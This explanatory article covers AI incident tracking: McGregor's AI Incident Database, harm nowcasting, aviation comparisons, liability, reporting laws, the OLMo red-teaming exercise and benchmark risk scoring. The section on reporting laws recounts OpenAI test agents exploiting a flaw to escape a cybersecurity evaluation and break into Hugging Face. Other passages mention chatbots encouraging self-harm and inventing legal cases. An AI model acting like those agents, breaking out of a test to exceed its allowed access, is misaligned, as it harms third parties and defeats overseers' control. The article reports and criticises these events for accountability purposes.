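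They tested the method on 75 autonomous vehicle incidents that the database recorded between July 2014 and February 2025. California requires companies to report collisions during testing, which gave them an independent record from 2019 onwards. The two monthly series had a correlation of 0.123, where 1 would be a perfect match. They were in the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement, was 0.062, so the database gave almost no information about which phase the collision record was in.

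Abraham and colleagues argue that a knowledgeable person can do better with the same material. By reading the reports, they identified three turning points: Waymo's early testing in 2016, the arrival of its rival Cruise in 2022 and Cruise's withdrawal in 2023. This is a plausible use of the database, but a weak test of their claim, because people who follow the industry already know its history. A fairer test would give the reports to experts who hadn't seen the answer. The turning points mark changes in the number of cars on the road, as the paper acknowledges, rather than in how dangerous each car was.

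The researchers had 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025, but no official record to compare them with. As a proxy for exposure, they used the number of stars, or user bookmarks, that eight deepfake tools had on the code-sharing site GitHub. They used Google search interest as a proxy for media attention. Raw counts surged in 2023, but the adjusted series rose in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months. This pattern persisted when the researchers changed the model's settings.

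The paper calls the later period "endemic and unmitigated", which seems to support the Guardian's headline, but its full six-phase rules produced "endemic and mitigated". The researchers chose the graver label because they knew of no intervention that had reduced the risk at a structural level. They also link the 2022 rise to Roop and FaceFusion, two face-swapping tools that were not released until 2023. Stars measure interest among people who use code, not the number of attempted frauds, and they miss commercial services. There seems to be a lasting increase in reported deepfake incidents, but when it began and how to label it are much less certain.

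McGregor concluded in a slide on the project that "Nowcasting is possible! But also super hard". Nowcasting means estimating the present situation from late or incomplete data. The results so far are better evidence that it is hard than that it is possible.

### Separating harm from exposure

In the classification framework by Mengesha and colleagues, the analyst first defines a narrow question by specifying who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm, and the period covered. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods, using official data if available and a combination of partial sources otherwise. When exposure is growing, the analyst labels the problem "escalating" if the rate of harm is rising and "mitigating" if it is falling. When exposure is shrinking, the corresponding labels are "concentrating" and "receding". If the evidence is too poor,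 the analyst must label the problem "unclassifiable".

To allow for error, the researchers run the calculation many times, varying the estimates within a plausible range. Driverless cars came out as mitigating, with a weight of 91%. The total count of a mitigating harm can still grow, as the crash count did.

Their main example is people who talk to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. They estimated that such conversations in the United States rose from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, and that those in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The share of conversations that went wrong in this way fell from 60% to about a third, and the framework gave "mitigating" a weight of 58.6%.

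The falling rate comes from OpenAI's tests of its own models on difficult cases, not from a separate count of harmful conversations. The researchers multiplied their estimate of all such conversations by the failure rate in those tests, and assumed that other companies' chatbots behaved similarly. The falling rate may be right, but this calculation can't confirm it.

The growth of deepfake investment scams was even harder to measure. The database had 13 matching incidents in 2024 and 21 in 2025. Over the same period, complaints to the FBI about all types of investment fraud rose from about 48,000 to 73,000, and reported losses rose from $6.57 billion to $8.65 billion. About 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI, with losses of $632 million, but the FBI's report had no section on AI before that year, so there are no earlier figures to compare these with. Older surveys suggest that only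 about 5% of fraud victims complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a consumer complaints organisation.

The exposure is even less certain, because it would have to include every failed attempt. Mengesha and colleagues suspect that attempts are growing faster than losses, which would mean that people are getting better at spotting the scams. Their evidence comes mostly from security companies' figures on other kinds of deepfake attack, and they sensibly judged the question unclassifiable. McGregor was more confident about the framework at NIST, where his slide included the line "We can do this at great scale and impact!" That confidence is reasonable for cars, whose operators publish mileage, but scammers don't publish how many calls they make. The failed call to the Cosens family is on record only because the family spoke to the press.

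## How past incidents could make new AI systems safer

One credible record shows engineers that a failure can happen, which is reason enough to test for it even if they don't know how often it occurs. McGregor's central argument is for recording a harm, finding its cause, turning the cause into a requirement or a test, and checking the next system against it. On Practical AI he likened the last step to a regression test, which programmers run after changing their software to make sure an old bug hasn't come back.

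McGregor's 2021 paper gave three examples of people who could learn from past incidents. A product manager planning a recommendation system for children would find Incident 1, in which YouTube Kids suggested inappropriate videos, and write requirements to prevent a repeat. An engineer working on a self-driving car would find an incident in which a camera in China mistook a bus advertisement for a jaywalker, and add such pictures to the safety tests. A social network's risk officer would learn that a translation program had turned "good morning" into "attack them", which led to the user's arrest. McGregor thought no technology at the time could rule out such errors, so the lesson was to label the text clearly as a machine translation.

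He also expected the record to help people win arguments at work, because colleagues who have seen a past harm can't claim they didn't know about it. But someone still has to decide how broadly each lesson applies. For example, a useful test based on the Chinese incident would include faces on posters, shop windows and printed shirts, not only on buses.

### The comparison with aviation

McGregor models AI incident tracking on aviation, where investigators keep shared records of accidents and near-accidents. In his 2021 paper, he wrote that deaths per passenger mile had fallen 81-fold since 1970, and he partly credited these records. The figure can't show how much the records contributed, because aircraft, navigation and training also improved for other reasons over the same decades.

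Aviation investigators can examine flight data and study both the machine and the crew, while the AI Incident Database's editors usually work from a news story. An airliner does a well-defined job, so a lesson from one crash often applies to many other aircraft. McGregor conceded in 2021 that AI does not operate in one fixed setting. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) listed a system that misread a shirt, a chatbot that allegedly influenced a teenager towards suicide, and face-swaps that defeated financial identity checks, and called them "profoundly different events with profoundly different causative factors".

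McGregor proposes a network of specialised databases, each run by people who know its field, with the AI Incident Database linking them and recording incidents the others don't cover. He wrote that after eight years the network had not developed as he had hoped.

Aviation reporting also depends on people admitting their own mistakes. McGregor calls this a blameless safety culture, in which the first occurrence of a failure is treated as a chance to learn rather than a reason to punish. US law also supports this by keeping the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause of an accident out of damages suits, although lawyers can use the facts its investigators collect. AI developers have no general protection of this kind, and McGregor accepts that their industry doesn't yet have a blameless culture either.

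### Has the database changed any product?

There seems to be no published evidence that an entry in the AI Incident Database has prevented a harm from recurring. In a 2026 post, McGregor credits the project with helping thousands of researchers, educators and engineers build safer systems, but he doesn't name one. Prevention is hard to observe, since incidents that never happen aren't reported. But a company that added a test because of an entry could announce it, and after eight years one would expect a few examples.

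The closest case involves OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. In the database's Incidents 541 and 623, lawyers filed court documents citing cases that chatbots had invented. During a public test of OLMo in 2024, a participant showed that the model readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong. Its documentation for the event could be read as supporting that use, so the organisers changed the text to rule it out. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) states that the change "substantially reduces the likelihood" of similar harm among responsible users.

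They didn't measure any such reduction. The organisers changed the documentation but not the model, and other Allen Institute documentation had already disclaimed legal advice. The participant's test also prompted the change more directly than the database did.

Ignorance may not be the main reason that failures recur, either, as Waymo's repeated trouble with construction zones suggests.

### Why companies keep their records private

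Companies know much more about their own failures than journalists do, and McGregor had hoped they would share this knowledge. In a 2026 post, he explains why they mostly haven't. Cataloguing an incident documents a harm, and a plaintiff needs a harm to sue. In US lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents from the other through discovery, so an engineer's frank account of a failure may become evidence against the employer.

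McGregor thinks this risk is growing as courts extend product liability to software. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and roughly 2,000 other lawsuits were awaiting the outcome. Many companies do collect what he calls "incident analogues", such as complaints and bug reports, that don't use the word "harm".

Elsewhere, on Into AI Safety, he praised liability as "among the most powerful forces in the universe" and criticised lawmakers for removing it where markets could have responded to it. These views are compatible but in tension, because the threat of a lawsuit gives a company reason both to make its product safer and to avoid recording how it is unsafe.

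McGregor therefore advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their own lawyers translate them into engineering requirements without increasing the company's liability. For instance, engineers might be told that a camera must detect a vehicle before it reads a plate, but not who was fined. He is working with Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, on how to organise this.

People harmed by AI have good reason to object to a procedure designed to limit liability, because they may need to show that a company knew about a danger, and the procedure could hide the best evidence of that. It wouldn't hide everything, since lawyer-client confidentiality generally protects communications, not the underlying facts. But other developers would learn nothing, and McGregor's original complaint was that the industry had no shared memory.

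In October 2026, a House Democrat released a draft bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes a different compromise. It would protect companies from liability arising from their participation in a reporting scheme. Victims might lose something under that arrangement too, but the government would get the information.

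### Should governments start with security?

McGregor advises governments to start with AI security incidents, label them clearly as such, and add other kinds later. Governments have coordinated data on software vulnerabilities for decades, and companies already cooperate on security. Records of malfunctions are politically harder to collect because they are also evidence for product liability, as McGregor told the NIST workshop.

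This is politically realistic, but it postpones action on harms that involve no attacker, such as wrongful arrests after false face matches or the faulty cuts to home care in Arkansas. McGregor's NIST slides contain a partial remedy. He noted that governments use a great deal of AI and so have their own interest in recording its malfunctions. A public agency could start by recording failures in the systems it runs, without waiting for developers to volunteer evidence of their own failures.

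The boundary between security and safety is also unclear. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that the agents exploited a software flaw to reach the internet during a cybersecurity test, and that about 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to find information that would help them in the test. McGregor's slides defined a security incident as one in which an AI system is the target. Here AI systems were the attackers, and no person had told them to attack. The incident was a security breach for Hugging Face but closer to a malfunction for OpenAI, so a register limited to attacks on AI systems could miss it.

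### Reporting laws after the Hugging Face break-in

On Practical AI in February 2026, McGregor said that incident reporting would eventually have to become mandatory because there are so many incidents and voluntary reports can't show how often they occur. He pointed to the EU's code of practice, which requires developers to report severe incidents, though he said the requirement had not yet taken effect in practice.

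California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models, to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. WSGR Data Advisor puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. But on 10 August 2026 an official from the emergency services office told lawmakers that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold".

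Mission Local explained that the duty covers a limited set of events outside evaluations. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI safety law beats New York’s to finish line* reported that lawmakers had also narrowed the hacking provision to cases of physical harm. The break-in began during an evaluation, and nobody reported a physical injury.

The public learned the details from OpenAI and from outside researchers it chose to give access. OpenAI limited their investigation to 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregularities in May. The researchers also agreed not to assess how well its safeguards had worked. California sued OpenAI on 16 November (Los Angeles Times, November 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). Other companies' lawyers may conclude that disclosure invites lawsuits, the reaction McGregor worries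 about, though Hugging Face could have revealed the breach even if OpenAI had not.

OpenAI also notified EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara for the Centre for the Governance of AI. But the EU rules don't require an independent investigation, nor do they require developers to routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

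McGregor has welcomed H.R. 9333, a bill that Representative Deborah Ross introduced on 18 June 2026. The House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0 a week later, and the full House does not appear to have voted on it since. The revised text, the committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026), would have NIST set up a national database for voluntary reports of AI flaws. A flaw would count even if nobody had intended harm and no harm had occurred.

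The bill does less about incidents. NIST would bring interested groups together to consider a voluntary process and to assess whether tracking incidents was worth the cost. McGregor likes the bill's attention to definitions and thinks a voluntary start is achievable, but the bill would not make reporting mandatory. PYMNTS reported that a stricter rival bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran would give AI companies seven days to notify the Commerce Department after discovering certain dangerous incidents, including a model's attempts to evade human oversight.

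GovAI's seven proposals address the gaps that the Hugging Face case exposed. Developers would have to report near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. Independent investigators would examine the serious cases, helped by data-retention rules and better ways to trace an action to a particular agent. Developers would have to plan repairs, the repairs would be checked, and the lessons would be shared across the industry. Trial safe harbours would encourage companies to report early and candidly. Together, the proposals would give AI much of what McGregor admires in aviation, including access for investigators and some protection for those who come forward.

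However, the proposals concern the largest developers. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) criticise New York's new AI law for defining its scope by the money and computing power used in training. They argue that such thresholds can't account for agents, and that the developer of a freely downloadable model may never see what it does when other people use it. They want incident reporting to cover the whole supply chain. That would make more sense for the traffic camera in Bath, because the council and its supplier had the relevant information.

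### Looking for flaws before anyone is hurt

Incident reporting starts after something has gone wrong. The OLMo exercise, held at the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas in August 2024, aimed to find weaknesses earlier. Over two days, 495 participants submitted 200 flaw reports, and the organisers paid out $7,400 from a $10,000 prize fund. The judges, who included staff of the Allen Institute and of McGregor's employer at the time, considered whether each flaw was important, was supported by the evidence and contradicted the model's documentation.

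The judges sent most reports back at the first stage of review. Hackers are used to proving a vulnerability with one working example, but a language model's answers vary, and every model sometimes gives a bad one. A single failure can't show whether the model fails once in ten attempts or once in a million. On Practical AI, McGregor said of the exercise, "Anecdote does not equal data in this instance". The judges introduced $50 awards for interesting single examples and kept the $500 awards for evidence of systematic failure. One security engineer resented the stricter standard at first, then learned to meet it and left with $2,350.

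The database, by contrast, accepts a single event. Each standard suits a different step of McGregor's argument, since an incident can suggest what to test and repeated tests can then show how often the system fails.

The exercise also showed that people can't report that a model has departed from its intended behaviour unless its developer has said what that behaviour is. McGregor and colleagues noted that developers tend to advertise a model as general and then exclude particular uses that prove unsafe. Safety engineers in other fields build evidence that a system is safe for a specific use. The researchers suggested combining the two approaches so that users would know which purposes a developer supports.

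### Better benchmarks

McGregor thinks the benchmark scores developers often use to describe their models have become poor evidence because the field is "drunk on progress". When developers train a model on a benchmark's questions or similar material, the score rises but no longer shows how the model will perform on anything else. He told Into AI Safety that everybody knows about the problem and tolerates it because the same methods keep producing more capable systems.

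BenchRisk catalogs the ways benchmarks can fail, much as the incident database catalogs failures of AI systems. In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) studied the documentation of 26 benchmarks and listed 57 ways a benchmark could mislead someone choosing a language model, along with 196 remedies. Each failure has a severity between 0 and 1 and an initial likelihood of 1, and its risk is severity multiplied by likelihood. A benchmark earns points when its makers' precautions reduce that risk.

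For example, the researchers gave a severity of 0.8 to letting developers run a benchmark as often as they like. Restricting runs cuts the likelihood from 1 to 0.3, which lowers the risk from 0.8 to 0.24 and earns the benchmark 0.56 points. The researchers add up the points in each of five categories and convert each total to a scale on which 100 means the precautions remove all known risk. "Longevity" is a benchmark's ability to stay informative as developers optimise for it. The table gives five of the results.

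| Benchmark | Longevity | Correctness | Comprehensiveness | Consistency | Intelligibility | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | 75 | 77 | 51 | 81 | 86 | 74 |
| ARC-AGI, private version | 52 | 76 | 44 | 62 | 69 | 61 |
| WinoGrande | 4 | 68 | 33 | 86 | 65 | 51 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11 | 41 | 52 | 37 | 61 | 40 |
| TruthfulQA | 0 | 42 | 31 | 79 | 37 | 38 |

All 26 benchmarks had significant weaknesses in at least one category. Only AILuminate and the private version of ARC-AGI scored above 28 for longevity, and both keep test material secret. Academic researchers usually publish their test questions so that others can repeat the work, but this also lets developers train on them. Sixteen benchmarks had no safeguard against defining a task too broadly for the questions to cover.

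AILuminate's win should be treated with some caution. The benchmark comes from MLCommons, where McGregor leads a workstream, and at least one BenchRisk author helped create it. Experts estimated the severities and the value of each remedy. When five of the researchers separately scored one benchmark, they agreed moderately (Fleiss' kappa of 0.53). McGregor and colleagues also haven't shown that people make better decisions with high-scoring benchmarks. They compared longevity scores with how quickly models caught up with human performance, but had only seven benchmarks and drew no conclusion.

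They also plan to let benchmark makers score themselves without submitting proof. The makers know details that outsiders can't see, but this is an odd choice for a researcher whose other project is to check developers' claims independently.

### Audits, markets and regulation

McGregor compares third-party AI audits to financial audits. If a company's balance sheet shows $10 million in the bank, the auditor asks the bank whether the money is there. An AI auditor would examine the evidence behind a developer's claim that a model is safe. Financial auditors can be liable for fraudulent reports, and McGregor recalls that the Enron scandal more or less destroyed the company's auditor.

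AI auditing is not yet an established profession. When a Practical AI host asked which incident might have turned out differently with an audit, McGregor didn't name one. He answered that accountants have had double-entry bookkeeping for centuries, while large language models are about five years old. His case for audits therefore rests mostly on analogy for now.

Auditors also need access. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual third-party audits of leading AI companies. SB 53 does not require these audits, so the Hugging Face investigators depended on OpenAI's terms.

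McGregor expects developers to take measurement seriously when customers stop buying unsafe products or when regulators keep those products off the market, and he wants both pressures. Reliable benchmarks and audits would let a company prove that its product is safer and charge for that safety. But some unsafe products are profitable, and he said that companies have "really great immune systems" for protecting profit. He advises employees who want their company to give up some profit for safety to work through public policy.

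In late 2025 McGregor welcomed the news that insurers had begun to exclude AI risks from their policies. He hoped this would leave the risk with the organisations that have the most power to reduce it. Whether it does depends on who holds the policy, since a car dealer who loses cover for a chatbot has little influence over the company that trained the model.
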